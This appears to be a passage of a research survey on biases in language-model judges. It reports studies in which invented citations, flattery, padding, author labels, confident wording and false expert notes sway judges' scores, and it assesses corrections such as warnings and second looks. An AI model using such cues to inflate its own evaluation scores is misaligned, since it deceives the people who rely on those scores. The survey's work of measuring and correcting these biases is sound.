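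Models may react more to the presence of a citation than to the prestige of its source. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real, invented or no citations, across 220,564 prompts. Both real and invented citations raised the rate of hallucination (false statements by the model), while the prestige of the publication venue had a negligible effect. The largest increases, of 3 to 22 percentage points, came from invented citations attached to true claims. The study measured error rates, not the scores that models give as judges.

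Results on labels that name the kind of author are mixed. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached such labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. Judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's, and those of unknown origin. On LitBench, a collection of creative writing, verdicts shifted by up to 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for a Gemini model.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found almost no such effect in newer models. They showed news comments, some containing a logical fallacy, to 505 people and to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each comment either had a label attributing it to a human, an AI or both, or had no label. People rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and at 2.40 when there was no label. In the models' ratings, no difference between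 any two labels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The newer models may be more robust, but the tasks also differ. A fallacy is a definite error that the judge can find, while story quality is less clear-cut, so a label can influence its score more. Nahar and colleagues also scored comments one at a time and did not use an expert label.

### Flattery of the evaluator

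Flattery had one of the weakest effects in the study by Hwang and colleagues, and its direction depended on the judge model. Qwen 2.5 14B raised its scores on all six benchmarks, by 0.1% to 2.1%, while GPT-4o lowered its scores on five of the six, by 0.8% to 2.2%.

Flattery may still matter when combined with other techniques. Flattery and Consistency together raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by 5.5% on average, compared with 1.1% for flattery alone and 2.4% for Consistency alone. Without a neutral control, even the small single effects are uncertain, and these judges are now old. The result is a reason to include flattery when testing a current judge, but it doesn't predict how that judge will respond.

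### Confident and hedged phrasing

Lee and colleagues built EMBER to test whether judges penalise expressed uncertainty. Its first part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer with phrases that express either certainty or uncertainty, without changing the factual answer, and human annotators corrected unnatural results. The judge received a reference answer and had to decide only whether the candidate answer was correct.

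The table shows how often five judges accepted the 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had originally produced.

| Judge | Neutral | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Candidates that hedged lost 19 percentage points when GPT-4o judged them but gained slightly when GPT-4-turbo did. Confident phrases did not help with any judge and hurt slightly with most. The neutral version did best with four of the five judges, but a test that compared only the confident and hedged versions would have shown a preference for confidence.

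The same bias against hedged wording can look like good judgment when the answers are wrong. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers in neutral wording and 88.6% in hedged wording. Its accuracy improved only because hedging made it more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. A test set made up mostly of wrong answers would hide the drop in accuracy on correct ones.

The second part of EMBER asks models to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction, across 823 pairs. When both responses were neutral, GPT-4o chose the correct one 93.3% of the time. When only the correct response was changed, hedging it lowered this rate to 88.3%, and adding expressions of certainty lowered it to 90.9%. For Llama 3 8B, hedging lowered the rate from 77.0% to 46.8%, and expressions of certainty lowered it to 67.4%.

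Penalties for hedging can reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8%. Training a model to admit uncertainty could by itself lower the model's evaluation scores.

Current judges seem less sensitive than earlier ones to how confident an answer sounds in simple factual comparisons. In the confidence test from *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, where the wrong answer is assertive and the correct one tentative, accuracy was between 92.4% and 99.0%. In the closest condition in EMBER, it was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 75.8% for Llama 3 70B. The questions differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Judges in the newer test also choose between a right and a wrong answer. They could still give hedged answers lower scores when grading them one at a time, without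 that penalty changing many of these choices.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 chat answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list in front of the old one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). The same judges rated identical answers as a tie, so the repetition appears to have changed their verdicts.

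#### The AlpacaEval correction

AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues found that asking the baseline model for shorter or longer answers changed its score. It scores 50% against itself by definition, but it won only 22.9% of comparisons with its ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for detail.

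They corrected for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference:

P(model m beats baseline b) = logistic(θₘ − θᵦ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψᵦ)γₓ)

The θ terms stand for the overall quality of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x, because a model may do better on some instructions than on others. Setting ΔL to zero in the fitted regression gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

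The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models scored by both, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The regression cannot distinguish filler from useful detail. A longer answer may include something that a reader needs, and the correction removes part of the credit for it. The regression also estimates the result at equal length from answers that differ in content, so comparing matched versions of the same answer remains the better test of padding.

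#### Newer judges and reversed effects

*Judging the Judges* used 50 matched pairs in which the longer answer was about 2.8 times as long as the shorter one. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B had the highest score, a strong preference for length, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash at +0.24 and GPT-4o at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest, a slight preference for brevity.

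*Reliability without Validity* reports near-zero length effects (0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), which seem to contradict this but don't show that filler has no effect on these judges' verdicts. The figures are correlations between verdicts and length differences in ordinary pairs of answers, where length varies together with accuracy, detail and other qualities. A judge may favour padding when the content is equal and still show no overall correlation with length.

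Some systems now favor concise answers over verbose ones, like the newer judges that marked padding down in the test by Lukassen and colleagues. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar reversal in reward models on school mathematics. An older model picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when that solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Four newer models picked it 75% to 85% of the time when it was concise and only 56% to 71% when it was verbose. A correction that penalizes length would make such systems' errors worse.

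### Warnings and second looks

Hwang and colleagues tested whether telling the judge to ignore persuasion would reduce the bias, using Qwen 2.5 14B on one benchmark. The instruction partly reduced the effects of Consistency and Pity but did not work against Identity or Reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the effects, because the persuasive claims often became part of its reasoning. The experiment was a weak test of warnings because, without them, the seven techniques had raised this judge's scores on that benchmark by no more than 1.8%, which left little to reduce.

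*The Judge Can Debias Itself* compares a standard prompt, a warning about the specific bias, and a second look in which the judge reviews its own verdict for that bias. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The length test uses school mathematics questions, and the other two use TruthfulQA.

| Cue | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
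| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

Warnings helped substantially against invented references but hardly changed the results for length, where a second look worked better, especially with Gemma. A second look also helps, though less, when nobody knows which bias to expect. When the second look was for "any systematic bias", Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80.8% on invented references and 94.8% on length.

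The warning improved the judges' scores against invented references, but the test can't show whether they assessed the citations or rejected any answer that had them. The answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would score 100%. Adding genuine references to some of the correct answers would distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters for research ideas and papers, where a judge that marks down all citations would penalise careful authors.

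### Why judges respond to these cues

Model judges may have learned some of these preferences from people. Developers often train models on human comparisons of answers, and a model can learn to favor whatever the raters preferred. In its review of earlier work, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes reward models that learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text was no more helpful. If the judges' preferences came from people, people should show the same biases.

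Human graders sometimes share language models' preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because human raters had a similar preference on the answers they analysed. Humans and models match less well on other cues. Lee and colleagues gave three human graders 100 answers in each wording, and the graders were 87.3% accurate on neutral answers, 87.3% on confident ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, author labels swayed people but not models. *Judging the Judges* reports that two human annotators preferred the version with headings and lists in an average of 57% of 30 matched pairs, while four of the five model judges preferred it in 73% to 97%. The models' preferences differ from those of careful human graders, although they might still reflect the habits of hastier raters in the training data.

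Another explanation, raised earlier, is that confidence carries real information about quality. EMBER separates this from a simple dislike of hedging because its factual part gives the judge a reference answer, so the judge doesn't need to infer correctness from tone. GPT-4o still rejected many hedged correct answers. Some hedges come close to declining to answer, so a strict judge might be justified in rejecting them, but the human graders didn't read them that way.

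Confident wording may also be a weak sign of accuracy in text that models write. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models' confidence in their own answers is largely independent of accuracy. The study measures stated probabilities, however, so it doesn't show whether confident wording is a sign of accuracy.

A third possibility is that judges rely on wording because they don't check the work. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including one for a problem it could solve when asked separately. Reasoning step by step reduced the failures to 6, and a reference answer reduced them to 3. The judges in the persuasion experiment had no reference answer and were instructed to return only a number. Repeating that experiment with reference answers would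 show how much of the persuasion effect depends on missed errors.

Checking is not always enough, though. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that used tools to inspect a database migration. It confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but a false note from a supposed expert led it to fail the run anyway, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99. This is a single example, and the note was in the judge's context, not in the work. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. On a second look, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 28 of its 106 errors on invented references. When it failed to correct an error, it typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased. A warning before the judgment corrected 62. For authority cues, at least, the problem seems to lie partly in how much weight the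 judge gives to information it already has.

Some apparent effects of wording may instead come from whether the judge model agrees with the claim. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked judge models to rate the persuasiveness of 27,756 arguments. Bare assertions that agreed with the models' trained beliefs scored higher than well-made arguments against those beliefs, even when the instructions said to judge rhetoric alone. Comparing versions of the same claim that differ only in wording avoids this problem.

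## Assertive and cautious wording in research papers

Conference submissions have no known correct score. Scoring two versions of a paper that differ only in wording can therefore show that wording changes the score, but not which score is more accurate.

The most detailed results come from Li and colleagues (August 2026), whose free rewrites of whole papers were discussed earlier. They took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, with 20 papers from each of six bands of average human score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in twelve ways, each meant to change one aspect of the presentation. This produced 2,880 versions. Another 1,200 rewrites combined or repeated changes, for a total of 4,080.

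Five judges reviewed the papers: Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each used a standard prompt and a strict one, and neither prompt identified the version being reviewed. The main outcome was an overall score out of 10, where 6 or more counts as acceptable.

### Six dimensions of rhetoric

The twelve rewrites cover six dimensions in two directions each.

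- Novelty stance is how firmly a paper states its supported claims, including the claim to be new.
- Evidence framing is how much the text draws attention to comparisons in the reported results, especially those in which the method does well.
- Scope framing is how widely the conclusions are said to apply. They can extend as far as the evidence allows or stay tied to the settings that the experiments covered.
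- Contribution salience is whether the paper announces and signposts its contributions or leaves them within the narrative.
- Technical register is how formal and explicit the technical passages are.
- Linguistic complexity concerns only vocabulary and sentence structure.

Suppose a method beats its rivals on eight of ten datasets. Evidence framing determines whether the text emphasizes the eight wins or only reports them in a table. Scope framing determines whether the conclusion covers a whole class of problems or only those ten datasets.

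The table shows the average change from the original paper's score across both rewriters, all five judges and both prompts. The gap in the last column is the first change minus the second.

| Dimension | First direction | Change | Opposite direction | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | More emphasis on comparisons | +0.289 | Less emphasis | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Novelty stance | More assertive | +0.187 | More cautious | −0.353 | 0.540 |
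| Scope framing | Broader | +0.136 | Narrower | −0.289 | 0.425 |
| Contribution salience | Signposted | +0.192 | Left in the narrative | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical register | More formal | +0.142 | Plainer | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Linguistic complexity | More sophisticated | +0.017 | Simpler | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Scores depended on how the paper presented its claims and results, while sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference on average. For each of the three dimensions with the largest gaps, more than 100 of the 120 papers scored higher in the first direction than in its opposite, as expected.

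Half a point is small on a ten-point scale, but it affects many decisions when papers cluster near the acceptance line. The share of reviews scoring at least 6 was 13 percentage points higher when the text emphasised its evidence than when it played it down. The difference was 12 percentage points for novelty stance and 9 for scope.

### Caution about novelty costs more than assertion gains

Compared with the original papers, cautious wording about novelty lowered scores almost twice as much as assertive wording raised them. For scope, narrower wording lowered scores more than twice as much as broader wording raised them. For evidence framing, the gain and the loss were each about 0.3.

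Cautious wording lowers novelty scores more than assertive wording raises them, and the difference is clearest under the standard prompt. The 95% intervals there are 0.26 to 0.42 points for the loss from caution and 0.06 to 0.21 for the gain from assertion, so they don't overlap. Under the strict prompt, the intervals overlap, at 0.28 to 0.45 for the loss and 0.15 to 0.33 for the gain.

Cautious rewrites may lower scores more than assertive rewrites raise them because the original papers are already assertive. Authors who submit to a competitive conference presumably state their novelty firmly, which leaves a rewriter little assertion to add and a lot to remove. The same difference in scores would then appear even if judges were equally sensitive to changes in either direction. To test this, an experimenter would need rewrites that move the text equally far both ways.

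Rewriting itself could also produce an asymmetry. If it lowered scores by 0.08 points, the corrected figures for novelty would be about +0.27 and −0.27, and the asymmetry would disappear. But rewriting doesn't seem to lower scores in general, because changes on two other dimensions, plainer technical language and less visible contributions, both raised scores slightly. The effect of rewriting can still differ between dimensions, and scoring a neutral paraphrase would have measured it directly.

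Whatever the cause, someone who writes more cautiously than is usual in the field can expect a lower score from these judges, even if the caution is appropriate.

### Judges differ in size and sometimes in sign

The averages hide large differences between judges. The next table shows the effect of novelty stance under the standard prompt, separately for each rewriter.

| Judge | Mean score of originals | Assertive, by GPT-5.5 | Cautious, by GPT-5.5 | Assertive, by Opus 4.8 | Cautious, by Opus 4.8 |
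|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | +0.12 | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | +0.23 | −0.33 | +0.27 | −0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | +0.29 | −0.38 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −0.06 | −0.50 |

Every judge scored the assertive version above the cautious one, whichever model did the rewriting. Sonnet 5 scored both below the original, but it gave lower scores to nearly every kind of rewrite, and it took off much more for caution about novelty than for assertion. A tester who compared only the assertive rewrites with the originals would therefore wrongly conclude that Sonnet 5 penalises assertion. Why it scores rewrites lower is unknown.

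The asymmetry isn't universal either. GPT-5 mini raised its scores for Opus's assertive versions as much as it lowered them for the cautious ones, and GPT-5.5 hardly changed its scores for its own rewrites in either direction. GPT-5.5 also gave its own rewrites no visible advantage over Opus's, which is mildly reassuring given the evidence that judges can favour text resembling their own.

The effect of evidence framing was also about half as large when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting as when Opus did, on the same papers and with the same judges. Under the standard prompt, the gap was 0.30 points with GPT-5.5 and 0.63 with Opus. Under the strict prompt, it was 0.52 and 0.92. A small gap may therefore occur because the rewriter changed little, rather than because the judge is robust.

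The judges also scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately. Novelty stance and evidence framing changed the contribution and soundness scores more than the presentation score, which is the one good writing should raise. Li and colleagues conclude that the judges appear to treat confidence and emphasis as signs of scientific merit.

### Low scores tend to rise and high scores to fall

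Human ratings of the papers made little difference to these effects, and rewriting did not consistently affect strong papers less than weak ones. The judge's own score for the original predicted the direction of change well. Under the standard prompt, emphasising the evidence raised the score by an average of 1.05 points when the judge had given the original between 1 and 3, and lowered it by an average of 0.19 when the judge had given it between 8 and 10.

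Much of this is what regression to the mean would produce, and the ends of the scale add to it, because a score near 10 has little room to rise. The comparison between the two directions is safer, since both start from the same original. GPT-5 mini's scores for Opus's rewrites show the difference:

| GPT-5 mini's score for the original | Assertive about novelty | Cautious about novelty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
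| 4 to 5 | +0.55 | +0.18 | 0.36 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.59 | −0.19 | 0.78 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.54 | −1.35 | 0.81 |

In the top group, assertive versions scored lower than the originals but 0.81 points higher than cautious versions.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, also report that low scores rose and high scores fell when abstracts were altered and the judges' random sampling was switched off. They argue that this rules out regression to the mean from repeated random measurement, but a similar effect is still possible. A judge without random sampling gives the same text the same score every time, but an accident of phrasing can still make that score unusually low. Any rewrite may remove the accident, so scores selected for being low will tend to rise even if the new framing has no effect of its own.

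### Strict prompts lower the scores, not the sensitivity

The strict prompt instructed the judge to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered the mean score for rewritten papers by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but the ranking of the papers stayed much the same (the rank correlation between the two prompts was 0.86).

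Under the strict prompt, the gap between the two directions of rewriting stayed at about 0.43 for scope, but grew from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty and from 0.46 to 0.72 for evidence. If anything, demanding evidence made the judges more responsive to how prominently a paper displayed it. The average effect of a rewrite hardly changed, from +0.003 to +0.020, but it is a poor measure of sensitivity because gains from one direction nearly cancel losses from the other.

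The strict prompt's effect on the gain from GPT-5.5's evidence-emphasising rewrites varied by judge. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gain rose from 0.05 under the standard prompt to 0.62 under the strict one, perhaps because the originals' lower average score (6.46, down from 7.72) left more room for an increase. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, the gain shrank from 0.36 to 0.03.

Li and colleagues also find almost no correlation (0.08) between a paper's gain under one prompt and its gain under the other. The prompt may change which papers benefit from rewriting, but noise in the scores could also produce a correlation near zero even if the true effects were stable. Most of the figures come from a single review of each version, so a paper's measured gain depends heavily on the one score its original received.

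In the short-answer tests, warning the judge about a particular bias helped substantially against invented references. A general instruction to disregard presentation seems to help less, possibly because a judge can look for a suspicious reference, whereas a paper's framing is spread through every paragraph.

### Repeated rewriting brings diminishing returns

Li and colleagues next changed all six dimensions at once, each in its first direction, then repeated the rewrite twice. With Opus as the rewriter, scores rose by 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two under the standard prompt, and by 0.46 and 0.62 under the strict prompt. A third round added little. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the total gain after three rounds was 0.08 points under the standard prompt and 0.15 under the strict prompt. Combining favourable changes didn't reliably raise scores more than making one at a time.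 Opus's combined rewrites scored 0.16 points above the average of its six single changes, but GPT-5.5's scored 0.07 below.

In all four combinations of rewriter and prompt, papers rewritten once and then revised using a review scored slightly lower on average than papers rewritten twice without one, by at most 0.07 points. Because the differences were so small and the two workflows started from separate first rewrites, this is better evidence that reviews have no large benefit than that they do harm.

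A separate experiment from June 2026, which revised only how papers were presented, found a larger average gain of 1.21 points out of 10. Stressing strengths helped more than answering criticisms. The two experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues fixed their rewrites in advance and kept every outcome, including lower scores. They note that earlier rewriting studies mostly looked for revisions that raise the score.

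### Did the rewrites leave the science unchanged?

Some of the rewritten papers may say something different from the originals, because Li and colleagues did not require each sentence to keep its exact meaning. They told the rewriter to preserve the methods, settings, reported values and findings, but it could reorganise passages, alter captions and tables, and change how the text interprets results. Automatic checks covered structural elements such as citations, labels, equations, code and figure files, so a sentence that claimed slightly more than before could pass if its citations were intact.

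This freedom was deliberate, but the objection has more force for some dimensions than for others.

Evidence framing is the most likely to justify a higher score, because spelling out a comparison that readers would otherwise have to work out from a table gives the judge relevant information. Scope framing may also justify a different score. A conclusion about ten datasets is a smaller claim than one about a class of problems, so a judge has some reason to rate the contribution lower. But both versions report the same experiments, and the narrower conclusion is at least as likely to be true.

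The objection is weaker for novelty stance. A cautious sentence about whether a method is new doesn't change the method or the earlier papers a reader could compare it with. It can still mislead a judge that has no access to those papers and treats the authors' caution as evidence. Such a judge is relying on the paper's description of itself, which is the problem the test was meant to detect.

So the 0.59 gap for evidence framing probably includes some effect of content, while the 0.54 gap for novelty stance is closer to an effect of wording alone. Neither figure shows how much of the gap is legitimate.

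### A test with tighter content rules

The October 2026 study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave the rewriter, Claude Opus 5, much less freedom. The model rewrote each section without seeing the rest of the paper. It had to keep every statement, add none, leave technical terms unchanged and preserve the length and structure. About 80% of the aligned sentences in the assertive versions and 72% in the cautious ones were identical to the originals.

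The effect persisted. The table shows the mean score out of 10 for 504 papers and how often each judge scored one version above the other. For the remaining papers, the judge gave both versions the same score.

| Judge | Original | Assertive | Cautious | Assertive higher | Cautious higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% |
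| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% |

All six preferences for assertive wording are statistically significant. The gaps in mean score run from 0.14 to 0.78 points, roughly the same size as the gaps for novelty stance in the freer experiment. The two studies shared only one judge, GPT-5.5, and defined confidence differently, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the similar gaps make it unlikely that changes in content explain the whole effect.

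The effect of wording on decisions depended on where a judge's scores lay relative to the acceptance line. With the line at 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of papers only in the assertive version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Gemma 3 had a larger gap in mean score between the two versions, but its decision changed for only 0.2% of papers because it accepted nearly all of them. Raising the line to 7 could make Gemma 3's bias change many more decisions.

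The judges preferred assertive wording in both accepted and rejected papers. The preference was significant in eleven of the twelve combinations of judge and acceptance status, all but Gemini 3.5 Flash on rejected papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried shorter review instructions only on Sonnet 4.6, and these made little difference.

#### Confidence and fluency

The same study compared writing styles associated with native and non-native English, and none of the six judges had a significant overall preference. Together with the near-zero effect of linguistic complexity in the freer experiment, this suggests that elaborate English by itself does little to improve current judges' assessments.

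Four of the six judges gave the native style higher clarity scores, but not higher overall ratings. Assertive wording had a much wider effect. All six judges scored assertive versions higher for soundness, significance and evidence, though only three rated them as clearer. A judge can therefore keep native style from affecting its overall rating and still give higher merit scores to assertive wording.

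In a comparison across 126 papers, all six judges more often favoured assertive text in the non-native style over cautious text in the native style, and the preference was significant for four of them.

#### Are hedges responsible?

This study found the same asymmetry between caution and assertion. All six judges scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, scored the assertive versions significantly above them. This may be because the cautious rewrites again differed much more from the originals than the assertive ones did.

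Three judges also scored the versions in which a program had added or removed only hedges or only boosters. Removing the added boosters from assertive papers lowered scores significantly only with Sonnet 4.6. Adding hedges to assertive papers lowered scores with all three judges. Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the unedited paper higher in 39% of cases and the hedged one higher in 6%.

Some of the apparent penalty for added hedges may be a penalty for awkward insertion, because adding boosters to cautious papers also lowered scores with all three judges. GPT-5.5 favoured the unedited version in 21% of cases and the boosted one in 7%, nearly the same as its response to added hedges (23% and 7%), although the program had inserted only about a third as many boosters as hedges. Inserting words by rule can make sentences clumsy, and a phrase that stresses certainty clashes with a sentence full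 of doubt. Adding the same number of neutral words to another set of papers would help separate the effect of hedging from that of awkward insertion.

#### Agreement with people is not enough

Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest relative preference for confident wording among the six judges, favouring the assertive version seven times as often as the cautious one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared three of the judges with human reviewers, and Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with the reviewers. It scored 0.882 on their measure of agreement, while individual human reviewers scored 0.835 against the average of the other reviewers.

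That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Scores near the human average do well on the measure, so a judge can do well by avoiding extreme scores, even if it can't tell good papers from bad. Sonnet 4.6 had some ability to tell them apart, scoring a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, with ties counted as half. But a judge can track quality moderately well across different papers and still change its score for any one paper because of the wording, so validation against human scores doesn't replace a test with matched versions of the same paper.

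### Titles

*TitleTrap* (Du, 2025) kept each of 100 computer-generated abstracts fixed and paired it with three titles. One title began with a coined name and a colon, one was a plain description, and one was a question. GPT-4o and a Claude model rated all three for clarity, originality and significance and chose the strongest.

When shown the abstract with the titles, Claude chose the title with a coined name and colon 100% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 99% of the time. When shown only the titles, they chose it 73% and 66% of the time, and most of their other choices were the question title. Plain titles had the lowest average ratings, though the paper's conclusion emphasizes the weakness of question titles more.

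These percentages are weak evidence of how much a title would change a paper's score. The judges were told to rate the titles, not the research, so a preference between titles isn't an error in itself. They also saw all three titles side by side, so even a slight preference can decide every case. The plain titles had to keep the coined name without the colon, which made some of them awkward. To measure the effect on a paper's score, a tester would show each judge one title with the abstract and ask only about the research.

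### Promotional language in grant applications

The experiments described so far tested models, but people may also respond to assertive wording. The best-known evidence on people comes from grant applications, in which applicants have to persuade a funder that their proposed work is worth funding.

Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, counted how often grant applications used 139 promotional terms, such as "unique" and "revolutionary". They had the full text of 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 applications from one American university to the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, both US government agencies. The data for all three funders included rejected applications, which earlier studies had usually lacked.

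A typical application had about one promotional word per hundred. In the Danish data, one more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding. The statistical model predicts a success rate of 14.8% for an application with the typical share of promotional words, and the same odds ratio implies a rate of about 20% for an application with twice that share. The American applications showed a similar association.

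This doesn't establish that the wording led to the funding. The model accounts for the applicant's age, gender, and earlier publications, citations and grants, as well as features of the text, but it doesn't measure the quality of the proposed idea. Applicants with a strong idea or promising early results may write more enthusiastically, in which case the words would accompany success without causing it. Matched versions are designed to avoid this problem.

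#### What the link says about merit

Peng and colleagues looked for signs that promotional wording reflects real qualities of the proposed work. They measured innovativeness with an index that is higher when an application's references combine earlier work in unusual ways. Each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with an increase of 1.4 points on this index, which had a median of 8. Funded projects whose applications used more promotional language also tended to produce more publications and to publish in journals with more citations per article.

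Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024) includes the stronger claim that promotional language is important for "actually conveying the merits of good ideas". The data are consistent with this claim but don't establish it. An unusual set of references suggests that an idea is novel, but not that the plan is sound. The index of unusual references also had no significant link with funding in the Danish data, so it can't explain why applications with more promotional words were funded more often. And researchers who promote their work well in an application probably do so in their papers too, which may help them publish in prominent journals regardless of the quality of the science.

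The paper also includes a computer-assisted experiment that varies the promotional words in the applications, which it presents as one possible explanation of how the words work. Direct evidence about funders would require giving review panels matched versions of the same application.

*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024) examined promotional language in 2,439 funded and rejected biomedical applications. Healio's *Women less likely to use promotional language in research grant applications* (2024) reports that men used more of it than women. If reviewers reward this language, they may partly be rewarding habits of self-presentation rather than differences between ideas.

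#### How far the human comparison reaches

Grant reviewers are only a rough comparison for language-model judges. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriter to avoid exaggerated or promotional statements, so their result concerns confident wording, which is milder than the promotional wording linked to funding. A reader could discount hype and still give hedged writing a lower score.

Human reviewers may be more biased by style than language models are. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small controlled experiment from 2020 in which human reviewers tended to rate identical abstracts lower when the English seemed non-native, though the experimenters called the evidence preliminary. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested language models, they found no significant overall preference of this kind.

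The grant data also come from a period when people wrote nearly all applications themselves. The Danish set ends in 2022, and Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that the use of language models in grant writing rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared late that year. A model can now add the same wording to any application, so a link found in the older data is a poor reason to let a judge give credit for that wording today.

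## Judging the novelty of short research ideas

Unlike a research paper, a proposal of a few hundred words has no results to weigh against its claims, so the judge has to guess whether the method would work. The judge can also interpret vague passages in the proposal's favour.

A proposal can look more novel than the work it leads to. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to execute ideas written by experts or by a language model. Each spent over 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. At the proposal stage, experts had rated the model's ideas as more novel. After execution, ratings for novelty and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. People gave the ratings at both stages,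 so the study doesn't measure how language models judge novelty.

Novelty also depends on earlier work, and a judge without a search tool knows only what it learned in training, which ends at a certain date and may not cover the relevant paper. If the judge doesn't recognise that paper, it may mistake a reworded method for a new one. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to trace 50 AI-generated research documents to earlier work. The experts found that 24% paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging the source. They were looking for copying, so an ordinary reviewer would probably have missed some of these cases.

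### Generated questions and questions from real papers

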